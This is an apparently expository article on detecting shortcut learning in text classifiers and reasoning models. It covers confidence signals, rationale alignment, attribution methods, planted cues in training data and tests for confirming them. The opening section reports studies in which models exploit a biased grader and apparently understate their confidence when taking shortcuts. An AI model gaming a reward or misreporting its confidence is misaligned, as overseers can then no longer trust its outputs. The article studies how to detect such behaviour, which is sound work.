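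In the hint settings, an answer counted as a shortcut if it was right with the hint and wrong without it. In the last setting, an answer counted as a shortcut if the biased grader accepted it and an honest grader didn't. These definitions use an intervention, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of estimating confidence at each step. One uses the probability of the correct answer. Another, self-consistency, samples eight answers and takes the share that agree. A third prompts the model to predict whether its answer will pass, and a fourth prompts it to rate its confidence as a number. Their own method, DACS, calculates the entropy of the probabilities for the next word or word fragment when the model has to answer, then reverses the sign so that a higher value means more confidence.

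The table shows the AUROC for detecting shortcuts from the area under the confidence curve.

| Confidence estimate | Maths: explicit, implicit, reward bias | Code: explicit, implicit, reward bias |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.748, 0.947, 0.100 | 0.630, 0.749, 0.307 |
| Self-consistency | 0.702, 0.923, 0.941 | 0.623, 0.716, 0.743 |
| Asking whether it will pass | 0.283, 0.437, 0.467 | 0.135, 0.261, 0.572 |
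| Asking for a number | 0.763, 0.406, 0.475 | 0.330, 0.588, 0.540 |
| DACS | 0.784, 0.874, 0.904 | 0.637, 0.774, 0.773 |

The 0.100 means the ranking was almost completely reversed. With a biased grader, the shortcut leads to a wrong answer, so the model gives the correct answer a low probability throughout. A more basic problem with this estimate is that, in practice, a team rarely knows the correct answer in advance.

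Asking the model about its own answer also often reversed the ranking. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as the model underreporting its confidence when it takes a shortcut. A simpler possibility for the hint settings is that low stated confidence just reflects difficulty, since the shortcut cases there are by definition questions the model gets wrong without help.

DACS was the most consistent estimate, though self-consistency beat it in two of the three mathematics settings. DACS took less than half a second per question, compared with about four seconds for self-consistency. It did worse on code, where answers are long and the first fragment may reveal little about the rest. That should be less of a problem for a classifier with short labels, as long as the labels begin differently.

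The study also compared CONFLENS with a judge that reads only the text. GPT-4o, asked to find problems in the written reasoning, had F1 scores of 0.22 to 0.38 on code with implicit hints, against 0.71 to 0.75 for CONFLENS. The comparison somewhat favours CONFLENS because the researchers tuned its threshold on labelled examples, but the gap is large.

### Premature confidence and flawed reasoning

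Four months earlier, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, studied a similar pattern in two models with 32 billion parameters. They interrupted the reasoning at eleven points, had the model answer immediately, and recorded how often these answers matched its final one. If agreement rose only weakly or not at all as the reasoning progressed (rank correlation below 0.4), they called the confidence premature.

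They then used another model, o3-mini, to check the reasoning for flaws, such as unsupported conclusions. They sometimes call these flaws "logical shortcuts", but a flawed step isn't a shortcut in the sense of a rule that fails on new data. All four benchmarks use multiple-choice questions.

| Benchmark | Flaws per response: premature, gradual | Responses with a flaw: premature, gradual |
|---|---|---|
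| CSQA, common sense | 0.47, 0.17 | 40.0%, 16.2% |
| GPQA, graduate science | 2.78, 2.50 | 91.5%, 81.9% |
| LSAT, legal reasoning | 5.84, 4.36 | about 94% for both |
| MuSR, multi-step reasoning | 1.14, 1.05 | 66.1%, 63.3% |

Prematurely confident responses had 2.8 times as many flaws as other responses on CSQA and 1.1 times as many on GPQA. The absolute differences were nearly the same, at 0.30 and 0.28 flaws per response, but GPQA responses had so many flaws overall that early confidence did little to identify the bad ones. The CSQA pattern also held among correct answers, where o3-mini found flaws in 12.5% of the prematurely confident ones and 3.7% of the others at a cut-off of 0.5.

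The flaw counts depend on another judge, o3-mini, and one published example looks doubtful. A question asks which idea James might *not* like. The model writes that he would probably favour option D and chooses option A. Gai and colleagues present this answer as contradicting the reasoning, but as quoted, it makes sense to reject D because James would like it. Replacing o3-mini with DeepSeek-R1 gave similar overall results, which makes the general pattern more credible but does not show that either judge was right about particular responses.

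CONFLENS uses the level of confidence, while the rank correlation measures whether confidence rises or falls over the response. A response that stays at 30% throughout counts as premature under the rank correlation, just like one that stays at 95%. Some "premature" responses may therefore be ones in which the model's confidence stayed low.

### When early confidence means an easy text

A model can be confident early because the question is easy. On CSQA, o3-mini found no flaw in 60% of the prematurely confident responses. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) cites evidence that on some tasks the model determines its answer before it writes its reasoning. Such a "pre-committed answer", as the paper calls it, may still be sound.

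Gai and colleagues found that, before any reinforcement learning, larger versions of Qwen3 were prematurely confident more often than smaller ones on chemistry questions, even when only correct answers were counted. They treat this as a weakness of larger models, but it could equally mean that larger models find more of the questions easy.

They also report that premature confidence increases with difficulty, which would count against the easy-question explanation. But they measured this on arithmetic puzzles, using agreement with the correct answer instead of the model's own answer. A model that never finds the correct answer has a flat curve near zero, and a flat curve counts as premature confidence. Accuracy was 79.2% on the easier puzzles and 19.1% on the harder ones, so failure to find the correct answer could by itself explain much of the increase.

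The CONFLENS tests on mathematics reduce this problem because Zhang and colleagues kept only challenging questions. In the hint settings, the answers they counted as faithful were ones the model could find without a hint, so those questions were probably easier for it. That should have made shortcuts harder to detect from early confidence, but early confidence still pointed to them. A confident wrong answer can also persist through a lot of reasoning. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a model that had to choose between walking and driving chose wrongly in 194 of the 204 answers in which it committed itself, and a long reasoning budget barely helped.

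Early confidence is more ambiguous in text classification, where the evidence for a label is often easy to find. The single-pass models in Delaunay's audit assign labels without writing any reasoning. A sound classifier should have high confidence in its label for a pale, clammy man with a blood pressure of 80/50 before it writes any reasoning. Neither study of early confidence tested ordinary text classification, and a threshold tuned on hard mathematics would probably flag most easy notes.

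The hospital can separate the two explanations by measuring the starting confidence again without the suspected cue. These figures are invented:

| Note | Starting confidence in "immediate", with header | Without header |
|---|---|---|
| Pale, clammy man, blood pressure 80/50 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Man with a sprained wrist | 0.95 | 0.30 |

Early confidence alone would flag both notes, although only the second depends on the header. For the first, the hospital should also test a version that keeps the header but removes the clinical signs, because either one may be enough to produce the label. If the model's confidence stays near 0.96, the header is enough by itself, whatever the written explanation cites.

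## Missed shortcuts and false alarms

The two-signal check works best on a shortcut like the triage header, where a few fixed words outside the accepted evidence make the classifier very confident. It can miss the many shortcuts that don't fit this pattern. It can also flag a sound classifier, usually because the reference evidence is incomplete.

### A shortcut word inside the rationale

One post in HateXplain compares "allowing refugees into your nation" to letting rabid foxes into a chicken coop. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* gives the human rationale as "allowing", "refugees", "rabid", "foxes" and "nation". These choices are reasonable because the comparison makes the post hateful and "refugees" names its target.

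Suppose a classifier has learned a cruder rule, that any post containing "refugees" is hateful. Nearly all its attribution falls on that word, so the share on the rationale is close to 100% and the check passes the post. The same classifier would call "the refugees need blankets" hateful. Intersection over union (IoU) doesn't solve the problem, because a classifier that relied on a single word of this rationale would score 1/5 whether the word was "refugees" or "rabid".

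A rationale shows which words matter in one text, but not how the classifier treats those words in other texts. A moderation team can partly make up for this by also listing words that may count as evidence but shouldn't decide the label by themselves.

### Synonyms, style and topic

A shortcut need not be a single word. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted seven kinds of shortcut in Yelp reviews, texts labelled with emotions, and beer reviews. They sorted the shortcuts into three classes:

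- **Occurrence.** They inserted "honestly" into none of the one-star Yelp reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all the five-star reviews. In a second version, they picked at random from 15 phrases with a similar meaning, such as "frankly speaking". In a third, they added "I wrote this review in" and a place, naming countries more often in good reviews and cities more often in bad ones. The places in the test reviews did not appear in training.
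- **Style.** A language model rewrote the reviews in formal or casual English, or in the manner of Shakespeare or Hemingway, and the style went with the rating.
- **Concept.** The task was to rate a beer's palate, roughly how it feels in the mouth. Zhou and colleagues attached a passage about aroma to reviews with high palate ratings and one about appearance to reviews with low ratings. In another version, they always attached an aroma review with the same rating as the palate review.

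The study fine-tuned BERT on each dataset, then tested it on texts with the same pattern and on texts with a reversed or mismatched pattern. The last column of the table is a judgement about the two-signal check, which the study did not test.

| Shortcut | Accuracy, same pattern | Accuracy, changed pattern | Could a word-level comparison reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" (Yelp) | 63.4% | 36.4% | Yes |
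| 15 similar phrases (Yelp) | 63.5% | 44.8% | Yes, if the team groups the phrases |
| Country or city (Yelp) | 65.0% | 38.1% | Yes, if the team groups the place names |
| Formal or casual (Yelp) | 60.8% | 41.5% | Probably not |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway (Yelp) | 60.4% | 33.3% | Partly, through words such as "thine" |
| Aroma or appearance passage (beer) | 78.8% | 66.4% | Only if the evidence is specific to palate |
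| Aroma review with the same rating (beer) | 91.2% | 69.5% | Only if the evidence is specific to palate |

Zhou and colleagues computed SHAP scores for the occurrence shortcuts, using 100 Yelp reviews. "Honestly" averaged 1.579 in favour of five stars, while ordinary words averaged −0.007, so a check could hardly miss it. The similar phrases averaged only 0.332 and the countries 0.193, although the place names reduced BERT's accuracy as much as "honestly" did. Part of the gap may arise because the effect of place names was split between countries and cities, which pushed the prediction the other way with an average of −0.111.

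Grouping flags by word can make a shortcut look like noise if it is spread across many words or phrases. The pattern is obvious when one word accounts for 120 flags. The same number spread over 15 phrases is only eight per phrase, and spread over the 46 countries in the test reviews, it is two or three per country. The team would also have to group flags by meaning, for example by counting all place names together.

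Reliance on style is harder to detect because the same words can be both stylistic cues and evidence for the label. One formal rewrite praises a beer's "remarkable equilibrium on the palate". A reader would mark "remarkable" and "equilibrium" as praise, and a classifier that responded only to their formality would match the reader's rationale perfectly. The real and fake news that Verma audited has a similar problem, because removing the news agency's name left enough editorial style to keep the classifier's score high.

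The beer shortcuts show that the result can depend on the choice of reference evidence. If the attached passage praises an "incredible smell", the word "incredible" will match a general list of positive words, but someone who marks only the evidence about palate will not mark it.

Larger models still had this problem. On the emotion texts, the macro F1 of Llama3-8B, a language model, fell only from 0.778 to 0.767 when Zhou and colleagues reversed the countries and cities, but from 0.735 to 0.421 when they reversed formal and casual style. The model relied on style, which a word-level check would probably miss, and hardly at all on place names, which the check could find. A2R, a method that picks out the sentences justifying a label and ignores the rest, had the same weakness on Yelp. Its macro F1 hardly changed for place names (0.505 to 0.501) but fell from 0.511 to 0.191 for style. A2R can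 discard a separate sentence about a country, but it can't remove style this way because style runs through every sentence.

Teams can introduce such shortcuts themselves. In *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?*, Shelat, Salvi and colleagues (2026) generated extra posts for the rarest categories in a suicide-risk dataset. One type of opening appeared in 16.8% of the generated posts and in none of the real ones. A classifier could use that opening to recognise a rare category, though the study did not separately test whether its models did.

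### Length

Zhou and colleagues did not test length, but an example shows why attribution can fail to detect it. Suppose staff write short notes in emergencies, and the triage classifier marks every note under 30 words "immediate". The note about the pale, clammy man has 20 words. Deleting any one of them still leaves a short note, so every word scores zero, and the share of attribution on the nurse's words is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. In a real classifier, small side effects would make some scores slightly different from zero, and the alignment score could then take almost any value.

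Suppose instead that the probability of "immediate" rises steadily as notes get shorter. Deleting any word then raises the probability slightly, so every word counts against the label. Shapley values have the same problem. They add up to the probability for the full note minus the probability for an empty one, which is negative here because the empty note is the shortest. If the team keeps only the words that support the label, it has nothing left to compare with the rationale. A result like this should prompt the team to test the effect of length rather than look for a single responsible word.

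### Word overlap and HANS

HANS tests whether a model assumes that one sentence implies another because they share words. A model that wrongly infers "the porter left" from "The nurse who called the porter left" relies on "porter" and "left", but a careful reader has to look at those words too. The model misreads how the words relate to each other, and scoring each word separately doesn't show this error.

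In *To what extent do human explanations of model behavior align with actual model behavior?*, Prasad, Nie and colleagues (2020) tested whether models with more human-like word scores do better on HANS. They used eight kinds of model, each trained with five random seeds. They measured alignment on ANLI, a dataset whose annotators wrote sentences to fool a model. Annotators who succeeded then explained why the correct label was correct and why they thought the model had failed.

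Prasad and colleagues converted these explanations into word scores in three ways. The simplest gave a word a score of 1 if the explanation repeated it and 0 otherwise, ignoring very common words. Another took scores from a model that had also read the explanation. For the third, three of the researchers judged which words the annotator had considered important in 60 examples.

They compared each set of scores with the size of the model's integrated gradients, ignoring their sign. If r is the correlation for one example, then

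alignment = tanh(average of [arctanh(r with its own explanation) − arctanh(r with another example's explanation)])

The subtraction removes agreement that would arise with any explanation, for instance because the model always gives certain words high scores. The other two functions convert the correlations to a scale suitable for averaging and back.

| Model | Alignment with the researchers' judgements | Accuracy on ANLI |
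|---|---|---|
| BERT, base and large | 0.39, 0.27 | 48.0%, 49.2% |
| ELECTRA, base and large | 0.33, 0.20 | 52.3%, 58.1% |
| RoBERTa, base and large | 0.31, 0.21 | 50.5%, 55.4% |
| LSTM | 0.29 | 40.0% |
| Bag of words | 0.04 | 35.8% |

The large version of each transformer was more accurate than the base version but less aligned. Alignment also had no statistically significant correlation with accuracy on HANS. The correlations were 0.04, −0.21 and 0.23 for the three kinds of word score.

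This is a good reason for a team using the two-signal check not to treat a high average alignment as proof that a model avoids overlap rules, but it is weaker evidence about individual flags. Prasad and colleagues measured alignment only on wrong answers, because annotators explained only those, while the check is most useful for right answers reached for bad reasons. The explanations also included the annotators' guesses about what had misled the model, so a model misled by exactly the words they expected could receive a high alignment score.

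### Real evidence and a shortcut together

When a classifier uses both real evidence and a shortcut, its alignment can look acceptable. BERT must have used both in the beer reviews with matching aroma ratings. Its score fell from 91.2% to 69.5% on the changed test, which always paired a palate review with an aroma review of a different rating. A model that used only aroma would have scored close to zero on that test, while one that used only palate would have scored about the same on both tests.

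The triage classifier can do the same. Suppose an empty note has log-odds of −1.5 for "immediate", and the header and the nurse's five words each add 2.5.

| Note | Log-odds | Confidence in "immediate" | Share of attribution on clinical signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header and clinical signs | 3.5 | 0.97 | 50% |
| Header only, sprained wrist | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0% |

With thresholds of 0.90 for confidence and 0.30 for alignment, the check flags neither note. The pale man's note has an alignment of 0.50, which stays above the threshold after correcting for chance, at (0.50 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.33. The header decides the label on the sprained wrist note, and the alignment there is very low, but the check doesn't examine that note because the classifier's confidence is below 0.90.

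### Shortcuts with moderate confidence

A shortcut can do a lot of damage without making the classifier confident. "Honestly" appeared in all the five-star Yelp reviews, 75% of the four-star reviews, 50% of the three-star and 25% of the two-star. If all five ratings are equally common, only 100 / 250, or 40%, of reviews with the word have five stars. A well-calibrated classifier that used only this word would therefore predict five stars with a confidence of 0.40. Zhou and colleagues didn't report confidence, and the rest of a review could raise it, but many of the affected predictions may well fall below a threshold of 0.90.

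The absence of "honestly" was an equally strong cue, because every five-star review contained the word and 40% of the reviews without it had one star. A word that isn't in the text can't receive attribution, so the check would not reveal this half of the rule.

Sending low-confidence notes to a nurse protects those patients, but a nurse who reads the notes one at a time may not notice the pattern. A team can look for the pattern by computing alignment on a random sample of predictions at every confidence level.

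### Labels defined by missing evidence

Some labels mean that something is absent from the text. The suicide-risk dataset that Shelat and colleagues studied has 1,635 posts and four risk levels. The lowest level is for posts that concern suicide but show no risk to the writer. Annotators chose each post's level first, then marked the words that supported it.

| Risk level | Posts | With marked evidence | Without marked evidence |
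|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator (lowest) | 611 | 23 | 588 |
| Ideation | 519 | 519 | 0 |
| Behavior | 391 | 391 | 0 |
| Attempt | 114 | 114 | 0 |

All 588 posts without marked evidence are at the lowest level, and they make up 96% of the posts at that level. Alignment has no meaningful value for them. Recall and the area under the precision-recall curve are undefined because both require dividing by the number of marked words, which is zero. The share of attribution on the rationale is zero whatever the classifier did. A program that uses this zero as the alignment score will flag every confident prediction on these posts, while one that replaces it with a perfect score will flag none of them.

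In the competition for which Shelat and colleagues built their system, an entry received a full score on a post without evidence if it marked no words. That rule works for a system that chooses which words to mark, but an attribution method gives every text a highest-scored word. Restricting the check to the 23 posts with evidence doesn't help much either, because they are the exceptions in their class.

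Labels such as "not toxic" and "can wait" raise the same difficulty, but leaving them out of the check can hide the worst failures. When the invented hospital replaces its form, the header classifier marks every new note "can wait", including emergencies. The missing header can't receive attribution, and "can wait" has no evidence words. If the hospital checks only "immediate" predictions, it gets no flags on the new notes.

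For these labels, the hospital can look for evidence against the prediction. A confident "can wait" on a note containing "blood pressure 80/50" deserves review, regardless of its attribution. This check will not find every shortcut, since many harmless notes contain the same misleading cues, but it covers the notes where the mistake is most dangerous.

### Training a model to match rationales

If poor alignment is a warning sign, developers may be tempted to train it away. Supervised Rational Attention, or SRA, adds a penalty when the model's attention differs from the words people marked:

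training loss = classification loss + α × difference between attention and rationale

A larger α gives more weight to matching the rationale, and the main experiments used α = 10. The penalty applies only to offensive and hateful posts, because normal posts have no rationale to match. The table compares SRA on HateXplain with an ordinary BERT whose attention also served as its explanation.

| Measure | BERT | SRA |
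|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.696 |
| IoU F1 (share of matches above 0.5 overlap) | 0.130 | 0.539 |
| Token F1 | 0.497 | 0.651 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | −0.013 |

The match with human rationales improved greatly, but the evidence is mixed on whether the model used those words more. The highlighted words alone supported the prediction slightly better, but removing them affected it slightly less. SRA also trained the attention of only one head, a component that combines information from different words. BERT-base has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers), so the other 143 could still draw on any words.

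The paper also suggests that SRA helps a model catch toxic posts about identity groups. SRA scored 0.835 on a measure of this, against 0.763 for an earlier model trained on rationales. But SRA's baseline, with α set to 0, scored 0.817, so most of the advantage must have come from something other than matching rationales.

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) tested more directly whether such training changes what a model uses. They trained sentiment classifiers to match rationales according to one attribution method, then measured the match with other methods not used in training. They scored the match by the AUROC for ranking marked words above unmarked ones, as a percentage, so 50 is chance. The attribution methods ALTI and DecompX trace information through several layers of the model.

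| Training | Top-layer attention | ALTI | DecompX | F1 on SST-2 test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 35.6 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 94.4 |
| Match top-layer attention | 78.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 94.3 |
| Match attention combined across layers, strictly enforced | 63.2 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 |

Matching the top layer raised that layer's score by 43 points but barely changed the DecompX score. Each layer of a transformer mixes information from different words, so by the time the top layer attends to the position of "dull", the numbers stored there may already reflect other words in the review. The model can therefore satisfy the penalty at the top layer while lower layers keep using the same cues.

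The stricter training did change the other attributions, so developers can make a model rely more on human rationales. But accuracy fell, and so did the average F1 on reviews from other sources, for example from 94.4 to 92.4 on Yelp. The looser training slightly improved average performance on other sources, apparently by avoiding some poor training runs. Ferreira and colleagues found no clear relationship between reliance on human-marked words and performance on new data. They tested only sentiment and one pretrained model, so the trade-off may differ for other tasks and models.

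A classifier trained this way can pass the two-signal check while still using a shortcut if the team measures alignment using the attribution method that training targeted. The team should use a different method, preferably one that responds to the whole model, and test that method with planted shortcuts.

### False alarms

The most common false alarm probably comes from an incomplete rationale. The nurse did not mark "unwell since breakfast", but a sudden onset can matter in an emergency. A classifier that gave those words 60% of its attribution would align poorly with the nurse's rationale, and asking the nurse again might be enough to show that the alarm was false. Prasad and colleagues note that several explanations of one example may be equally valid, although their dataset has only one per example.

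Such gaps can easily produce more false flags than correct ones. In the earlier example with 10,000 confident predictions, the check correctly flagged 350. If the rationales omitted the decisive evidence for just 5% of the 9,500 sound predictions, those gaps could add 475 false flags.

The way a team builds its list can also leave gaps. Prasad and colleagues removed very common words from one of their sets of scores. That avoids rewarding a model for using "the", but standard lists of common words also include "not". A sentiment classifier that correctly relied on "not" in "not good" would look misaligned if "not" had been removed.

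Valid cues that people overlook are harder to handle, because asking the same annotators again may not help. Suppose the classifier predicts danger from a combination of drugs that no nurse has linked to it. One test is whether the combination also predicts danger at another hospital with different forms and habits. If it does, the first hospital has reason to ask a specialist before calling the combination a shortcut. That result wouldn't prove that the combination causes the danger, but it would make it less likely that the link is an accident of one hospital's paperwork.

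Sometimes the label is wrong, which makes a rationale written to defend it a poor reference. SRA's output differed from the HateXplain label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two researchers reviewed these posts and judged that 335 had labelling problems, such as a "normal" label on a post with derogatory language about a group. They didn't review the other posts, so their result doesn't show how common bad labels are overall. Removing the 335 posts raised accuracy from 0.696 to 0.814, but some increase was inevitable because all of them had been counted as errors.

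Annotator disagreement and unfaithful attribution also cause false alarms. The check examines high-confidence predictions, and saturation at high confidence can distort their scores.

### Using explanations to find biased predictions

A list of suspect words can catch some of the shortcuts that a rationale conceals. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested this idea for hate speech. They used comments that mention race, gender or religion, and left out slurs, which can be fair evidence of toxicity. For each comment, they replaced the group's words with those of other groups and measured

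unfairness = |p(original comment) − average p(comment with another group)|

Here p is the probability of the label that the model originally predicted. They then computed attributions on the original comment and took the score with the largest absolute value among the group's words. If explanations can reveal biased predictions, this score should be high when unfairness is high.

Fourteen variants of attribution gave very different results. Deletion worked best for BERT, while gradient methods that used the L2 norm worked best for Qwen3, a 4-billion-parameter language model. Methods that averaged the gradient did considerably worse, as they had in the tests with planted shortcuts. Wang and colleagues also found that a method's faithfulness did not determine how well it detected bias, so a team should test a method on its own task.

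They compared attribution with Qwen3's own judgement on about 4,000 comments that mention race. Unfairness is in percentage points.

| Method | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Qwen3 whether its answer relied on bias | 86 | 0.065 | 2.59 |
| Ask Qwen3 for five important words, flag if one names a group | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
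| Flag the half with the highest L2 gradient on the group's words | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3's responses acknowledged bias in very few cases, and those cases were less biased than the rest. The gradient separated the two halves well on average, but the correlation between its flags and unfairness was only 0.194, so a flag doesn't precisely measure how biased a single prediction is.

The test somewhat favours attribution, because the score and the measure of unfairness both depend on how the model responds to the same words. The researchers also knew those words in advance. A moderation team with such a list could swap the groups and measure the change directly. Attribution may take less computation when there are many groups to try, but it won't find a bias that works through words missing from the list.

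Wang and colleagues also trained models to put less attribution on the group's words, which reduced several kinds of bias. Deletion and most L2 gradient methods could still detect biased predictions afterwards, but attention became much less useful, especially when the training had targeted attention. This supports checking a model with a different attribution method from the one used to train it.

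Explanations were much worse at choosing the fairest model from several candidates. None of the methods consistently matched the simple baseline of swapping groups in validation data and measuring unfairness. Scores that rank predictions within one model may not be comparable across models, particularly when some of the models have been trained to change their attributions.

### Better tests for each kind of shortcut

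The signals below are what a team should expect if its attribution is reasonably faithful, except in the last row.

| Shortcut | Expected signal | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word outside the evidence, such as "Rapid" | High confidence, poor alignment, the same word in many flags | Remove or replace the word |
| Word inside the rationale, such as "refugees" | High confidence, good alignment | Score suspect words separately, then swap the group |
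| Synonyms or a category of words | Poor alignment, with flags spread over many words | Group the words by meaning and replace the whole group |
| Formal, casual or personal style | Often good alignment, with no single word responsible | Rewrite the text in another style with the same content |
| Length | Scores near zero, or nearly all against the label | Add or remove neutral sentences |
| A related topic, such as a beer's aroma | Good alignment with a general word list, poor alignment with task-specific evidence | Attach a passage with a different rating |
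| Word overlap | Often good alignment | Use pairs like those in HANS, where overlap gives the wrong answer |
| Real evidence and a shortcut together | Moderate or good alignment | Remove the real evidence and keep the cue |
| A cue that predicts the label only some of the time | Confidence below the threshold | Measure alignment at every level of confidence |
| A missing word or missing evidence | Undefined alignment, or no attribution on the cue | Add evidence for another label and see whether the answer changes |
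| Any shortcut in a model trained to match rationales | Good alignment on the attribution used in training | Use another attribution method and remove the suspected cue |

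## Confirming and acting on flags in moderation, medicine and law

A flag only suggests that the classifier used a shortcut for one prediction. To confirm it, a team edits the suspected cue without changing the real evidence and checks whether the classifier's answer changes. If the answer changes, the team still has to decide whether the cue is a shortcut and what to do about the classifier.

### The confirmation test

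1. **Choose the cue.** Words that may stand in for one another belong together, so the triage header counts as one cue of three words. The team edits every occurrence in the text.
2. **Swap it for something neutral.** "Rapid assessment form" could become "General admission form", provided the training notes don't tie that title to either label. A swap usually disturbs the text less than a deletion.
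3. **Keep the evidence fixed.** Someone who knows the task checks that the edited text still deserves the same label.
4. **Make a control edit.** In a second copy of the original, the team changes a harmless passage of the same length.
5. **Test the other direction.** The team adds the cue to texts with the opposite label, and adds a neutral title to copies of the same texts.
6. **Repeat on every text that contains the cue,** including those the check did not flag.

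The control matters because any edit can unsettle a classifier. The check also selects texts with high confidence, which is partly luck, so almost any edit will lower the average a little. Subtracting the control removes both effects:

cue effect = fall in log-odds after the cue edit − fall in log-odds after the control edit

Log-odds are the better scale here because large changes barely show in probabilities near 1. The figures below are invented and continue the earlier example, in which the header supplied 70% of the evidence for "immediate".

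| Version of the triage note | Log-odds | Confidence in "immediate" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.50 | 0.97 |
| Header becomes "General admission form" | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Control: "brought in by" becomes "here with his" | 3.45 | 0.97 |
| Header kept, nurse's five words removed | 2.75 | 0.94 |

The cue effect is 3.50 − 0.05 = 3.45. Without the header, the classifier is undecided about a pale, clammy man with a blood pressure of 80/50. With the header and none of those signs, it is still 94% confident. If the hospital adds the header to a note about a mild earache and confidence in "immediate" rises from 0.12 to 0.82, while a neutral title leaves it at 0.12, the hospital has confirmed the header's effect by both removing and adding it.

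The result from one note could be a fluke, so the hospital repeats the edits on all 206 held-out notes that contain the header. Suppose 138 notes change label only after the header swap and three only after the control edit. If the header mattered no more than the control passage, those 141 notes should split about evenly.

The test confirms that the classifier uses the header, but not that using it is wrong. Swapping "aspirin" might also change some labels, and the cardiologist could reasonably defend the classifier's use of that word.

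### How rare a cue can be

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* reports a similar test on film reviews. The researchers cut each review to two sentences around an actor's name, then put one actor's name only into positive training reviews and another's only into negative ones. The names appeared in 0.3% of the training set, about 72 of 24,862 reviews. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, and tested it on about 10,000 reviews, each with its original name and with the two planted names.

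| Accuracy on | "Good" actor | Original name | "Bad" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative reviews | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When a name appeared in the opposite class, accuracy fell by 33 points on average. The model misclassified two thirds of negative reviews that named the "good" actor.

As a control, the researchers used random names of the same gender and length. One model correctly classified 83.1% of positive reviews with a random name and 63.5% with the "bad" actor's name. Replacing a name therefore did little harm to accuracy unless training had tied the new name to a label.

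The cue had a clear effect even when it appeared in only 0.1% of the training data, roughly 25 reviews. At 1%, the model misclassified every review that had a name from the opposite class. With a name at 0.1%, accuracy fell by 4 points even when only 80% of the reviews containing it were in one class.

A stronger model reading whole reviews might resist the cue better, since two sentences contain little real evidence and GPT-2 got only 77% of the original reviews right. But a cue this rare is worrying for anyone who relies on held-out data. If it appears in 0.1% of reviews, a random set of 1,000 would contain it about once, and the name would probably agree with the label. A team has to insert the cue into other texts to test it.

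### Moderation: what a confidence threshold lets through

Moderation teams can't read every post, so one plan is to let the classifier handle the posts it is confident about and send the rest to people. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested this plan with Jev and Laya, two of the single-pass decision models. They counted how many answers had a confidence of at least 0.8 and how many of those were right. The last column below is calculated from the others.

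| Posts and model | Accuracy on all posts | Share at 0.8 or above | Accuracy at 0.8 or above | Share of all errors that skip review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky, Jev | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% | 31% |
| Tweets (OLID), Jev | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% | 30% |
| HateXplain, offensive or normal, Jev | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% | 36% |
| Bluesky, Laya | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% | 21% |

For Jev, the threshold selects more accurate answers. On Bluesky, moderators could skip nearly three-quarters of the posts, but they would miss 31% of the model's errors. On HateXplain, a quarter of the accepted answers were wrong. Laya's confident answers were slightly less accurate than its answers overall, so the threshold would be useless for Laya.

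Mazzoni and Failla didn't test shortcuts, but the effect of one is easy to work out. On 10,000 posts like those from Bluesky, Jev would accept 7,190 answers and get about 410 wrong. Suppose a new slang word spreads to 300 of the accepted posts and makes the model confidently wrong on all of them. About 17 of those answers were already wrong, so the errors rise to 693 and accuracy on accepted posts falls to 90.4%. The review queue doesn't get longer, and the moderators see nothing unusual.

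Retraining on the moderators' corrections wouldn't help much, because moderators correct only the posts they see. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would also fail if the slang word produces a confidence of 0.95. The team needs to review some confident answers, starting with those whose evidence looks poor.

In the Jev results above, each request included five similar posts and the past decisions on them, which Mazzoni and Failla call precedents. If a moderator swaps a word and the system then retrieves different precedents, either change could alter the answer. To confirm a flag on these models, the team should first test the swap with the precedents fixed, then repeat the test with new ones.

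Rule names can also influence a model. On a set of posts about Facebook's hate-speech policy, Mazzoni and Failla replaced the readable policy names in the precedents with arbitrary codes. Jev's accuracy at deciding whether a post broke any rule rose from 78.2% to 83.3%. The precedents were otherwise the same, so the readable names must have been misleading it on some posts.

### Diagnosis codes: when a mismatch is only a second mention

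Hospitals assign standard codes to diagnoses, mainly for billing and records. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny and colleagues, 2025) compared what two coding models rely on with evidence that professional coders had marked. The test set had 61 discharge summaries and 586 pieces of evidence. Only one of the models was trained on marked evidence.

| Match between the model's words and the coders' | Average probability, trained on evidence | Average probability, not trained on evidence |
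|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| All evidence found, extra words close by | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Partial | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| None | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Exact matches did not have the highest probability. Probabilities varied widely within each row, with standard deviations of 0.29 to 0.39, so many codes with no matching evidence must have had high probabilities. Confidence is therefore a poor substitute for checking the evidence here. But the study covered only codes that the coders had assigned, including some the models missed. Nobody had marked evidence for the codes a model assigned wrongly, so the table can't show whether a confident mismatch suggests an error.

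Many mismatches were harmless. Two of the researchers reread the cases with no match and judged that 46% of one model's words and 53% of the other's meant the same as the coders'. These figures are rough because the two researchers had only basic medical knowledge and ignored the context. The coders had marked just enough to justify each code, while the models often highlighted the same condition elsewhere. For example, one model highlighted "hypertension" in four places.

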